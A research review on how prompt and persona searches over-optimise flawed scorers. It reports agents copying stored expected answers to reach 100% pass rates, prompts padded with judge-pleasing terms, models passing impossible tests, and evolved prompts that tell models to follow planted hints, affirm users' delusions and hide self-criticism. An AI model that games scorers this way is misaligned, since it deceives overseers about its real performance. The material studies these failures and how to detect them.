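In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether making models warmer makes them agree with users more. They trained five models on replies that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound warmer without changing their content. The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. Yet four of the five models scored about the same as before on standard knowledge and mathematics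 tests. Training three of the models to be cold did not cause a similar rise in errors, so warmth was probably responsible.

The test that changed only the system prompt is more relevant to a persona search. When users stated false beliefs, instructions to be warm lowered accuracy by up to 14 points in Qwen-32b and 12 in Llama-70b. These were the largest drops, and prompting generally had smaller and less consistent effects than training. The models are also old now.

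A similar problem arose in 2025 through training instead of prompting. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o made the model noticeably more sycophantic, though tests before the launch had looked good. The update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from users, which the company thinks probably contributed.

None of this work ran a persona search on real customers' ratings. Such a search would soon favour warm personas because they score well, and nothing in the ratings would stop it from favouring personas that are warm to the point of agreeing with customers.

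### Measuring the turning point

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of over-optimisation in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which learn from examples to predict which of two replies a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised a language model to score highly on them, and used the large model to check whether the replies had improved.

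One of their methods was best-of-n selection, in which the model writes n replies and the scorer picks one. To measure how far this moved the model from its starting behaviour, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy π and a baseline π₀, it is

d = E[ log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ],

averaged over tasks and over replies drawn from the new policy. It is zero if nothing has changed, and large if the new policy often gives replies that were rare before. The true reward, measured from its starting level, closely followed

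α√d − βd,

where α and β depend on the scorer. For small d the first term dominates and the reward rises. It peaks when √d = α/(2β) and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a curve of the same general shape. Larger scorers and more training data reduced the harm.

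Random error in the scores can't produce this curve by itself. If the scorer's errors are independent normal noise, higher-scoring replies are still better on average, though only part of their lead is real. For the true reward to fall, the scorer has to be wrong in a particular way about the replies that score highest. Gao and colleagues suggest that optimisation leads to replies unlike the ones the scorer learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the scorer may keep rewarding length when extra words no longer help.

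Later work found the same rise and fall in other settings. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows it for best-of-n selection on grade-school mathematics with several reward models. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the pattern is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. Wahi notes, however, that the same analysis also allows steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by a recovery, depending on the scorer's errors.

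A better scorer puts off the turning point, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, varied the number of comparisons used to train the scorer from 600 to 300,000. They conclude that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log C, d),

where C is the number of comparisons and d is the divergence allowed. In its simplest form, this means that 500 times as much data supports only about 40% more improvement. The two limits should also grow together. With few comparisons, allowing more divergence mostly gives the search more room to exploit the scorer.

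### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose the Proxy Compression Hypothesis as a single explanation for flattery, padding, invented reasoning and over-optimisation. People want many things from a reply, and a scorer compresses them into one number. Very different replies can then get the same score, as when a judge gives equal marks to a valid proof and a convincing fake.

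Optimisation amplifies these errors because it favours whichever high-scoring behaviour is easiest to produce. If sounding thorough is easier than being thorough and earns the same marks, the search will tend to drift towards it. The scorer and the model can also adapt to each other. For example, the shop might notice the padding and add "replies must be brief" to its checklist, and the next search might then produce replies so brief that they leave out the remedy.

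Wang and colleagues call over-optimisation "a structural guarantee" when the objective is compressed. Wahi disagrees and has the better argument, because a single number can rank every available reply correctly even though it leaves out almost everything about them. The compression hypothesis helps sort known failures, but it doesn't predict which scorers will fail or how soon.

Wahi builds on the hypothesis by comparing three ways of optimising against the same scorer: training the weights, selecting among outputs, and rewriting the prompt. Training can make a very rare behaviour common, though it may take a lot of feedback to find that behaviour. Selection can only return replies the model already produces, so a rare exploit takes many samples to find. Rewriting the prompt can change many replies at once through one instruction, which may be a useful rule or a way to fool the scorer.

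Wahi shows what we can and can't conclude from ranking these methods by how far each can move a model from its baseline.

### Distance from the baseline

Let M be the range of the scorer's error, meaning the largest value of R̂ − R minus the smallest. Then

|g(π) − g(π₀)| ≤ M√(d/2).

The proof takes two steps. When the probabilities of replies change, the average of any quantity with range M changes by at most M times the total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of replies. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most √(d/2). If M is 1 and d is 0.02, the gap can change by at most 0.1.

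The bound also implies that if the score rises by more than M√(d/2), the true reward must have risen too. But by the same argument, a score between 0 and 1 can never rise by more than √(d/2). The guarantee is therefore useful only if M is well below 1, and relying on it requires knowing in advance that the scorer's error differs little between any two replies.

Harmless changes can also make d too large for the bound to be useful. Suppose the assistant opens 1% of its replies with "Good morning", and a new persona makes it do so every time. That change alone makes d at least log 100, or about 4.6, which raises the bound to at least about 1.5M. The gap can't change by more than M anyway, so the bound adds no information.

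Wahi's second result is that if one set of policies contains another, the larger set's worst gap is at least as large as the smaller set's. For example, a shop that raises its prompt limit from 50 words to 500 can still use every prompt it could before, so the worst available prompt can't get better. The search may never find that prompt, though, and a search over a smaller set may find a bad one sooner.

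Neither result implies that policies farther from the baseline are more dangerous, and Wahi gives a small counterexample. A model has three possible outputs, all worthless, so the true reward is always 0. The scorer wrongly gives the second output 1 and the others 0. The gap is then the probability of the second output.

| Policy | Probabilities of the three outputs | Divergence from baseline | Gap |
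|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Far | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.280 | 0.15 |
| Near | 1/3, 0.40, 4/15 | 0.013 | 0.40 |

Suppose one search can choose between the baseline and the far policy, and another between the baseline and the near policy. The first search can move about 20 times as far, but its worst gap is the baseline's, 1/3. The second search has a worst gap of 0.4, because the near policy moves towards the scorer's mistake while the far policy moves away from it. The true reward never changes, so this is an example of a misleading score, not over-optimisation.

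### Five replies and two scorers

Wahi's longer illustration does include over-optimisation. Its five outputs can stand for five kinds of reply from the shop's assistant. Scorer A overrates two rare replies, d and e. Scorer B is nearly right about every reply except reply a, which is the most common and is worthless.

| Reply | Baseline probability | True reward | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
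| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Multiplying each true reward by its baseline probability and adding up gives a starting value of 0.3085.

Wahi compares three methods. Flexible optimisation, which stands in for training, can shift probability freely among the replies. It multiplies each reply's baseline probability by exp(λR̂) and rescales, with λ rising to 20. Best-of-n selection uses up to 4,096 samples. Bounded prompting can shift probability only along one fixed direction, forwards or backwards. It multiplies the baseline probabilities by exp(tf), where f is −1, 0, 1, 1.5 and 2 for the five replies and t must stay between −2 and 2. Positive values of t shift probability towards the replies lower in the table, and negative values shift it towards reply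 a.

The results below are true rewards. The values 0.608, 0.095 and 0.000 follow from Wahi's formulas, and Wahi reports the others.

| Method | Scorer A, best along the way | Scorer A, at the end | Scorer B, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible optimisation | 0.666 | 0.398 | 0.095 |
| Best-of-n selection | 0.680 | 0.100 | 0.000 |
| Bounded prompting | 0.608 | 0.603 | 0.042 |

Under scorer A, selection works best with eight samples. With 100 samples, the score rises from 0.78 to 0.95, but the true reward falls to 0.29, which is worse than not optimising at all. A set of eight samples includes reply e only about 4% of the time. With 1,000 samples, e is almost certain to appear, and the scorer will pick it.

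Bounded prompting looks much safer, ending with a true reward of 0.603, because the limit on t happened to stop it just after its peak. Doubling the limit would have brought the true reward down to about 0.40. Nobody could have located the peak from the score alone.

Under scorer B, the same limit gives almost no protection. The search selects t = −2, which gives the worthless reply a probability of 92%. The score rises from 0.75 to 0.87 while the true reward falls from 0.3085 to 0.042. The exploit was already the most common reply, so a small shift was enough. This prompt moves the model less than the helpful one did, with a divergence of 0.44 against 1.22. Wahi's bound limits the change in the gap to 0.44 under scorer B and 0.78 under scorer A. The actual changes were 0.39 and 0.20.

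Two methods that each help on their own can do harm when combined. Wahi warns that a prompt can make an exploit more common and selection can then amplify it. Under scorer A, bounded prompting raises the probability of reply e from 0.5% to 11%. If the shop then has the scorer choose the best of eight replies, e wins 60% of the time and the true reward drops to 0.23, compared with 0.603 for prompting alone and 0.680 for selection alone. A shop that evolves a persona and also picks among several replies should test the two together.

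These results are all exact calculations on made-up distributions, and Wahi ran no language models. They prove that such outcomes are possible, but they can't show how often real searches produce them. In experiments with real models, though, Biddulph and Carroll found that GEPA generally increased hacking and lowered the true reward when they gave it deliberately flawed rewards.

### Short prompts and small edits

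Best-of-n selection limits how far behaviour can move from the baseline. The divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.2 for eight samples and 3.6 for 100. Limiting prompt length makes the number of possible prompts finite but sets no comparable bound, because any one of those prompts may change the model's behaviour a great deal.

Changing a few words in a prompt can change a model's behaviour a lot, while a long addition may have almost no effect. The prompts for the two warm hosts in the shop's table differ by only a few words, yet one host checks the order record and the other accepts whatever the customer claims. In the GEPA experiments, a few pieces of trivia were enough to ruin a model's performance on mathematics problems.

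Limits on edits have further loopholes. One edit can replace a whole block of text, and small changes can build up over many rounds even when each round has a limit. A short rule can also contain an answer memorised from the search tasks. Wahi still recommends limits because they make changes easier to review and reduce how much evaluation material gets into the prompt at once.

The shop can estimate the divergence directly if it has access to the model's probabilities, which many hosted models don't provide. It generates replies under the new prompt, calculates each reply's log probability under both prompts, and averages the difference. A small divergence doesn't prove that the new prompt is safe, because even a small change in the replies can exploit a weakness in the scorer and make behaviour worse. The shop also has to check specific behaviour, such as how often each persona agrees with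 a customer whose order record shows that they are wrong.

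## Failures seen in running optimisation loops, and the safeguards used

The fullest account of these failures in working systems is *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report that preceded the same author's formal paper. Over several months, Wahi ran loops in which one model rewrote a prompt and another scored the results. These loops revise a single prompt instead of breeding a population, but like evolutionary search, they keep whatever scores well. Wahi measured progress with ten test suites. Nine covered contract review and legal compliance, with 9 to 100 cases each, and in the tenth a model rated the quality of code in 54 software directories.

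Wahi sorts the failures into four classes and counts eleven kinds, though the list has twelve entries:

- Judge bias: the judge overrated tidy code, treated a stray semicolon as worse than an illegal three-year contract term, failed correct explanations that lacked a stock phrase, and rated less accurately when it had to give the score before the reasons.
- Faults in the scoring software: it turned missing ratings into 3s, crashed on correct answers in an unexpected format, and failed accurate quotations that left out standard wording.
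- Wrong labels: a data pipeline reversed some human decisions, and one case had an absurd expected answer.
- Reward hacking: agents copied stored answers, a prompt copied the judge's vocabulary, and a judge tuned on 15 directories did much worse on all 54.

Some of the judge's errors were large. One program never released the memory it used, so it would crash under sustained load. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, and a human expert gave it 1.

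### A deleted rubric that won

An early version of one loop tuned the prompt of a judge that rated code, to reduce the average distance between the judge's ratings and human reference ratings on a five-point scale. One rewrite replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without the rating fields the software expected, and the software filled in a 3 for every missing rating. The human average was closer to 3 than to the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The loop promoted the broken prompt, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

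Software that treated a missing rating as a failure would have exposed the problem at once. So would comparing the judge with a baseline that ignores the code and always answers 3. That baseline's error is 0.92, lower than the original judge's 0.96.

The opposite fault can eliminate a good candidate. Another rewrite changed the requested output from a single record to a list of findings. The agent's answers were correct, but the scoring script couldn't read a list and crashed.

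### A perfect score from stored answers

In early runs on a suite of 47 contract cases, agents could open files, and their working folders still held the results of earlier tests. An agent would list the folder, open a results file and copy the expected answer. The pass rate was 100%, and it fell to 68.1% after Wahi removed the stored results and the file tools. The same thing happened on five other suites, where runs with access all scored 100% and runs without it scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

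The clean runs removed the legitimate use of tools along with the answers. In one tool-free baseline, four cases timed out because the prompt included an instruction to read a reference file that the agent could no longer open. The 68.1% may therefore be lower than the agent could achieve honestly with its tools. A cleaner test would keep the tools and remove only the answers.

Isolated execution, in which each run starts in a fresh environment that contains only what the task needs, would have prevented the copying. Wahi discovered the problem because one case in the suite mistakenly required the agent to flag a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No sensible reading of the contract supports this, so an agent that flagged it had almost certainly seen the expected answer.

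Other projects have had similar leaks. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026) reports that an audit invalidated the first run of a benchmark for software agents because the agents could reach the reference solutions. But isolation doesn't stop a search from overfitting to its own tasks. The search in *Harmony Harness* (2026) disabled the network and restored the scoring files after every edit, yet some of its evolved programs treated every security bug as the same type.

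### Explanations in the judge's own words

For each case, the compliance suites separately marked whether the agent classified the clause correctly, quoted the right passage, and gave an explanation that matched the human reviewer's. An LLM judge marked the explanations and favoured certain stock terms. The optimiser changed the prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision at finding violations did not improve.

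Comparing the three scores could have revealed this, because one rose steeply without a matching improvement in detection. Having people score a sample would probably have helped too, but new test cases scored by the same judge would not have.

The rise from 23.1% to 80.0% is hard to interpret. This kind of judge had also failed sound explanations for lacking a stock phrase, so the agent may have deserved part of the increase from the start. Unless Wahi pooled several suites, the two rates also cover different numbers of cases. No single compliance suite has more than 19 cases, so within one suite 23.1% must be 3 out of 13, and no whole number of cases out of 13 gives 80.0%.

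### A wrong label that removed correct rules

Human reviewers had decided whether each clause broke the rules, and a pipeline converted their decisions into labels. It labelled a clause compliant whenever the record lacked a particular piece of text, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement lacked tax clauses that the law required. The agent correctly flagged the omission, but the judge marked this as a false alarm because it contradicted the incorrect label. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the prompt to prevent the supposed error, which raised the score but made the agent worse at its job.

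Marking such records as "unknown" would have avoided this, as would checking for labels that contradict the reviewers' comments. Testing on held-out cases might not have caught it, because their labels came from the same pipeline. A person reviewing deleted rules would have had a good chance of noticing, since few lawyers would agree that a contract no longer needs its tax clauses. Both this failure and the deleted rubric began when software filled in a plausible value instead of reporting that the value was missing.

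### How an edit gets accepted

Wahi's answer to these failures is a system called PROCTOR, which divides the work so that the model proposing an edit can't apply it. Only a coordinating agent, the orchestrator, can open files, run tests or change the prompt. Each round has five steps:

1. A critic model reads the failed training cases and diagnoses the cause, without suggesting any wording.
2. An optimiser model turns the diagnosis into a small edit.
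3. Fixed rules reject the edit if it adds more than one example, makes more than two changes to the instructions (five for an approved restructuring), or tells the model to read files, search or run commands. They also reject it if the edited prompt no longer parses or its output format has changed.
4. A "teacher" model judges whether the edit is general, well structured, concise and possible to follow.
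5. The orchestrator applies the edit, reruns the training cases, and keeps or undoes the change.

Write S for the current prompt, p for the edit and S ⊕ p for the edited prompt. M(p) is 1 if the edit passes the fixed rules, T(p) is 1 if the teacher approves, and R is the pass rate on the training cases. The orchestrator applies the edit only if

M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1,

and keeps it only if

R(S ⊕ p) ≥ R(S).

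The loop rejects an edit that breaks a fixed rule or lowers the pass rate, even if the teacher approves it. Running the tests last also uses the fewest tokens. On a suite of 100 cases, diagnosing, drafting and grading an edit used about 15,000 tokens, while running the tests used about 45 million.

The fixed rules overrule the teacher, which reads the edits, but not the judge that marks the agent's answers. Wahi's description of them as having authority over LLM judgement is therefore only partly true. On the contract suites the judge determines R, so an edit that fools it can satisfy the whole rule. The preamble of stock terms would have passed if it was short enough and the teacher had approved it. Deleting the tax rules would also have raised R.

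PROCTOR's frozen test cases offer some protection against edits that fit only the training cases. The orchestrator splits a suite once, never shows the other models the held-out part, and reads only the overall pass rate for that part. A warning appears if the training score rises but the held-out score doesn't. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey of similar systems, warns of an extreme case in which a program looks up the answers to the visible checks and fails completely on hidden ones.

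Most of Wahi's suites were too small for this safeguard. Seven had fewer than 20 cases, and PROCTOR holds out no cases from suites that small. On the largest suite, one optimisation run raised the training score by 11.1 points (nine more passes out of 81) and the held-out score by 10.5 points (two more out of 19). Wahi considers such similar gains unlikely to be a coincidence, but rerunning an unchanged suite often changed the number of passes by one.

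### Canary cases

The absurd case about the full stop led Wahi to plant such cases deliberately. These are called canary cases, which are tests that a system can't legitimately pass. The name comes from computer security, where a canary token is a fake credential that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use reveals an intruder. For example, the shop could add a complaint about a late parcel and set the "correct" reply to offer the customer £17.43 and a blue umbrella. If a persona passes, someone should look for leaked answers before trusting any of its scores.

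A canary can reveal a leak even when nobody knows how the answers got out. Prompts that flatter the judge and rules deleted because of a wrong label go undetected, since both raise scores on ordinary cases. Wahi's later paper adds that passing a canary is a warning sign, not proof of cheating, because a coincidence or a badly written case could also produce a pass. It also recommends leaving canaries out of the main score. They should be kept out of the training cases too, because a canary fails in every honest run. The critic would keep reporting that failure, and the optimiser might eventually write a rule just to pass the canary.

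Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, had already built benchmarks on this principle. They altered coding tests to contradict the written task and told the models to follow the written task, so any pass meant the model had taken a shortcut. For the larger of their two benchmarks, they also ran the original correct solution and an empty edit against every altered test, and discarded the few tests that either one passed. This check is worth copying for any canary.

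In tests on models that are now old, GPT-5 passed 92% of impossible short programming tasks under a loose prompt, but only 1% under a strict prompt that told it to stop and report any faulty tests. On the normal version of the problems, the prompts compared showed no significant difference. Scoring prompts only on normal problems would therefore not have favoured the strict one, while including impossible problems would have revealed the difference.

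Zhong and colleagues also tried restricting access to the tests. Hiding them cut cheating to almost nothing but made the models worse at the real tasks. Making them read-only preserved honest performance and stopped models from editing the tests, but not from writing code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it.

### What the safeguards stopped and what they missed

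Over about 50 rounds, PROCTOR logged 13 rejections or reversals. Six edits passed the fixed rules and the teacher's review but then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Three edits contained instructions for the model to read files or run commands. Two exceeded the fixed rule's limit of one example per edit, but the optimiser hadn't been given that limit and its instructions allowed three.

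The last two entries, the deleted rubric and the canary that exposed the stored answers, are weak evidence for the finished system. Wahi says elsewhere that only a human audit caught the deleted rubric, and the canary was still an accident at the time.

Several weaknesses remain. The teacher is an LLM judge, and the text it reads is written to win its approval. It can send an edit back up to three times, and the optimiser keeps a record of its objections, so the final version may satisfy the teacher without being better. The scan for tool instructions recognises only the phrasings on its list. Wahi found no mechanical remedy for a judge that ranks small faults above serious ones or rejects sound explanations because of their wording.

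Four rewrites of the judge's rubric didn't improve its exact agreement with the reference ratings either, which ranged from 42.6% to 46.3%, compared with 46.3% for the original. Making the judge give its reasons before its score raised agreement to 51.9%. Wahi reports this as a gain of 9.3 points over the previous round. Compared with the original rubric, the judge matched the reference ratings on 28 directories instead of 25, based on a single run of each version.

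The reference ratings are also uncertain. Engineers rated only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model calibrated on their scores rated the other 39. One version of the judge matched 80% of the human ratings on a tuning set of 15 directories but only 51.9% of the ratings on all 54. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting. The tuning set was probably the 15 directories that the engineers rated. If so, the judge matched only about 41% of the calibrated model's ratings, and errors in those ratings could explain some of the drop.

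All of this comes from one author's account of a private system that ran on one family of models, and each pass rate comes from a single run. The author did not compare the loop with a version that lacked the safeguards. The report is good evidence that these failures happen in real work, and its explanations of how they happened are convincing, but it can't show how common they are or how much PROCTOR reduces them.

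Other systems provide some independent support. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a self-improving research agent in which strong models exploited lenient scorers four times, usually within one round. But a search doesn't always increase hacking. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) measured hacking on 38 programming tests that weren't used for selection. The rate fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for a later descendant, compared with 39% for an agent designed by people. The search kept the scores agents worked towards separate from those used to select them. This may have helped, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

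### Tighter limits on a safety prompt

*SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) sets stricter conditions for a narrower job, evolving the safety instructions of an agent that uses tools. Such an agent may receive harmful requests from its user, or read a web page or email in which an attacker has planted instructions. Each edit can change only one component, such as the safety prompt. The model that writes the edits may not alter the tools, tasks or scoring, or include task identifiers, hidden labels or final answers in its edits. For each edit, it must also state the expected benefit, the risk to ordinary work and how to undo the change.

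The old and new prompts then run on the same tasks. If J is the average reward, SafeEvolve accepts the new prompt only if

J(new) ≥ J(old) + δ,

where δ is a required margin, and only if the new prompt respects several hard limits. It must not let new attacks succeed, increase the agent's help with harmful requests, cause many more invalid tool calls or badly damage ordinary work. A higher average can't make up for breaking one of these limits, whereas PROCTOR's single pass rate can hide a serious new failure behind two small improvements.

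The margin matters because PROCTOR also keeps edits that change nothing. *Phantom Guardrails* (2026) found that optimisers sometimes write rules against failures that never happened. These rules don't affect the score, so they pass a test based only on failure counts and build up in the prompt. A margin would keep most of them out.

SafeEvolve also avoids edits that raise a judge's score without improving the agent's behaviour, because it uses fixed rules to check which tools the agent used and what happened in a simulated environment. This works when software can detect the failure, such as the agent sending a private file to a stranger. Rules for judging whether a change to a contract is wise would be much harder to write.

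With the model's weights fixed, the evolved prompt reduced Qwen3.5-4B's score for complying with harmful requests from 56.5 to 43.5, and its performance on ordinary tasks barely declined. A second small model, Qwen3-4B, also became safer, but its success rate on ordinary tasks in one benchmark fell from 20.0% to 11.7%. The hard limits couldn't prevent this drop because they applied only to the tasks used in the search.

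Evolution may not account for all of the safety gain. The evolved prompt's sentence about unsafe requests is unchanged from the hand-written starting prompt, and the changes mostly concern missing details, planted instructions and repeated tool calls. If the baseline agent ran without the starting prompt, much of the improvement could have come from the hand-written text. Testing the starting prompt on the same benchmarks would show how much of the gain came from evolution.

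Mao and colleagues also tried updating the safety prompt while training the model. Compared with training under a fixed evolved prompt, this raised the success rate of planted instructions in one benchmark from 5.0% to 10.7% and lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 57.1% to 47.6%. They conclude that a series of updates needs stronger overall checks than those they applied to each edit.

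These safeguards also depend on uncorrupted feedback and an acceptable goal. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) found that corrupted feedback can steer prompt optimisers towards harmful prompts. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* reports that evolutionary search found personas that reduce refusals.

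## Whether the evolved prompt shows what was learned

Someone reading Wahi's prompt could have noticed that its tax rules were gone, but nobody could find the same mistake by looking at the weights of a retrained model. This is the main safety argument for searching over prompts, and it has three steps:

1. The weights stay fixed, so whatever the search has learned must be in the text.
2. The text is in plain language, so people can read it.
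3. A reader can therefore find a bad strategy and remove it.

Biddulph and Carroll tested this by running a prompt search with deliberately flawed rewards and checking whether the resulting prompts described the exploits. Prompts that caused a lot of reward hacking usually did describe them. But each step has exceptions, and the third is the weakest because people can understand every sentence of a prompt and still be wrong about what a model will do with it.

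### Three flawed rewards

Biddulph and Carroll used GEPA, which rewrites prompts after examining earlier runs, to evolve system prompts for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with about 30 billion weights. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each wrote the new prompts in separate runs. The researchers also trained the Qwen model by reinforcement learning on the same rewards. They chose exploits that a model can carry out without written reasoning.

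The first setting used multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Half came with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a black square next to one option or fake grading code. The model earned its reward by giving the hinted answer on those questions and the correct answer on the rest.

In the second setting, a simulated user asked about a delusional belief, for example that the new streetlights were watching them. Summaries of past conversations showed whether the user trusted AI blindly or checked its advice. The reward for replies to sceptical users depended on five reasonable criteria, including empathy, a realistic explanation and a suggestion to talk to a person, while the reward for replies to trusting users depended on how strongly the reply agreed with them.

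The third setting was a word game. The model had to link two words through a chain in which each pair of neighbouring words appears in a common phrase, such as "fast food". It also had to list reasons why each link might be invalid. The judge read these criticisms before marking the links, so an honest model risked losing points.

Three measures describe the results:

- Hacking rate: the share of responses that use the exploit, counting only tests where the exploit is available.
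- True reward: the score under a corrected rule. The correct answer always wins, the five criteria apply to every user, and word chains get the average of two marks, one for the chain without its commentary and one for honest self-criticism.
- Monitor recall: among responses that use the exploit, the share for which an LLM judge finds the exploit stated in the text. For an evolved prompt, the judge reads the prompt. For a trained model, it reads the reasoning trace, which is the working the model writes before its answer.

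The table shows the highest-scoring prompt for the black-square hint and for each of the other two settings. The last two columns describe a shortened version of each prompt.

| Setting | Proxy reward | True reward | Hacking rate (%) | Characters | Characters, shortened | Proxy reward, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted questions (black square) | 0.89 | 0.39 | 100 | 664 | 208 | 0.82 |
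| Trusting users | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92 | 3,537 | 1,927 | 0.76 |
| Word chains | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92 | 1,787 | 663 | 0.65 |

All three prompts state the exploit openly. The first contains a rule about the black square that "overrides all facts, logic, and Question text". The second has the model sort users into believers and sceptics and tell believers that their intuition is correct. The third includes the instruction "Never say 'Invalid' or express doubt about your own answer."

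The model followed every black square, so its true reward of 0.39 came entirely from the half of the questions that had no hints, where it was right about 78% of the time. In word chains, only 8% of replies contained honest self-criticism. The true reward averaged 0.24, so the chains must have scored about 0.40 when the judge did not see the commentary. Confident commentary therefore accounted for roughly 0.23 of the 0.63 proxy reward.

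### Prompts compared with reasoning traces

In all three settings, when a model hacked often, evolved prompts stated the exploit more reliably than reasoning traces did. The gap was largest in word chains, where recall among models with high hacking rates was 0.93 for prompts from searches with instructions to look for exploits and 0.01 for traces. A trained model could leave out the self-criticism without writing down a plan to do so.

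With trusting users, recall from the traces was about 0.45 at the highest hacking rates. Biddulph and Carroll estimate that it would have been about 0.75 with Claude Opus 5 as the judge instead of GPT-5, so the size of the gap depends heavily on which model judges the traces. On hinted questions, the gap was also narrower because the Qwen model often mentioned the hint even before training.

Prompts were easier to judge than traces. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5 disagreed on 4.2% of 500 sampled prompts and 18.0% of 500 sampled traces. A trace can show the model moving towards the hinted answer without giving the hint as the reason, whereas a prompt usually contains a direct order. Two people each labelled 120 of the judges' decisions, and the judges agreed with them 88% of the time.

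These results cover only exploits that need no written reasoning, where traces should be least useful. If an exploit requires planning, as many in programming do, the plan often appears in the trace, and Biddulph and Carroll don't expect prompts to have the same advantage. They also tested only one model as the reader of the prompts.

A bigger limitation is that three of the four versions of the search instructed the models writing the prompts to include exploits, so the resulting prompts would naturally describe them. These models had seemed to avoid suggesting exploits, so the instruction also included an explanation that the tests were simulated and would harm nobody.

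Biddulph and Carroll checked this by analysing the searches without the instruction separately. On hinted questions, recall was almost the same. In each of the other two settings, only one of nine such searches reached a hacking rate above 60%. In word chains, that search's prompts had a recall of 0.32, far above the traces' 0.01 but far below 0.93. For an ordinary search that finds a flaw by accident, the evidence is therefore good on hinted questions but limited elsewhere.

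They reply that being able to ask for exploits is an advantage of prompt search, and this is right when the goal is to test a scorer. Before evolving its real persona, the shop could run a search with instructions to fool the judge, read the winning prompts, and fix any flaws they describe. Finding no exploits wouldn't prove that the judge is sound, but the real search couldn't use any exploit the shop had already fixed.

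### Taking the exploit out

When the scorer can't be repaired, the remaining option is to edit the prompt, which Biddulph and Carroll call sanitisation. After the search, they gave Gemini 3 Pro the evolved prompt and a description of the exploit, and told it to remove every part that could cause the exploit and leave the rest alone. On average, this lowered the proxy reward, raised the true reward and reduced hacking in all three settings.

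In word chains, when the researchers told the editing model which exploit to remove, the hacking rate fell from 47% to 25% and the true reward rose from 0.39 to 0.49. When they gave it only a general instruction to remove strategies that exploit flaws in the scoring, the hacking rate was 43% and the true reward 0.41, hardly different from before. In the other two settings, the general instruction worked about as well as the specific one.

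Word chains were harder because the editor saw only the system prompt. "Do NOT include critique" looks like a harmless formatting rule to anyone who doesn't know that every user asks for a critique. Someone checking a prompt for exploits therefore also needs to know what users will ask for.

The edited prompts also show what honest improvements the search had found. One prompt for hinted questions shrank to a single sentence about how to format the answer. A prompt for trusting users ended up calling for the same response to everyone that it had called for with sceptics, which was sympathy, a statement that no evidence supports the belief, and a referral to a professional. This response closely matches the five criteria, so it earns a high true reward. Yet Biddulph and Carroll don't think maximising those criteria would be good in practice. Their true reward is also a proxy, and removing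 the known exploit doesn't undo the search's adaptation to it.

One edited word-chain prompt has a different problem. The editor deleted a biased critique section, which left a response format with places for the chain and the phrases but none for criticism. A model that follows this format closely will still omit the critique. This may partly explain why a quarter of the replies still showed hacking after sanitisation. The editor was told not to add instructions, but a person could add an honest critique section in one line.

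Long prompts are harder to check, so the researchers also tried to shorten them. Gemini 3 Pro divided each prompt into removable pieces and proposed five sets of deletions in each of 20 rounds, with access to the scores from earlier attempts. The method kept the Pareto frontier of length and reward. Most prompts could lose over half their text while keeping at least 95% of their reward, and the shortened versions still described the exploit.

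Shortening can make an instruction less explicit, however. One type of hint was a message that claimed to reveal the correct answer, and the original prompt told the model to use the letter in that message. The shortened version tells the model to check for such a message and, if there is one, format its answer as "Answer: <letter>", but no longer tells it to choose the claimed letter. The proxy reward was still 0.85, so even if the model answered all the questions without hints correctly, it must have followed the hint on at least 70% of the others. A careful reader could work out that the prompt leads the model to follow the hint, but someone skimming it might take it for a formatting rule.

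### What the text leaves out

Keeping the model's weights fixed does not guarantee that the evolved prompt shows what was learned. Apart from chance, any difference in behaviour between two prompts is due to their text, but the text may not describe that behaviour, especially if the model already behaved that way.

This happened in an early version of the word game, in which the request for criticism was vaguer. The model rarely criticised itself under any prompt, so adding "don't criticise yourself" would hardly have raised the score. Similarly, if the shop's model already flatters customers, a search that rewards flattery may produce a persona that never mentions it. To find out what a reward encourages, it is better to start with a model that doesn't already do it.

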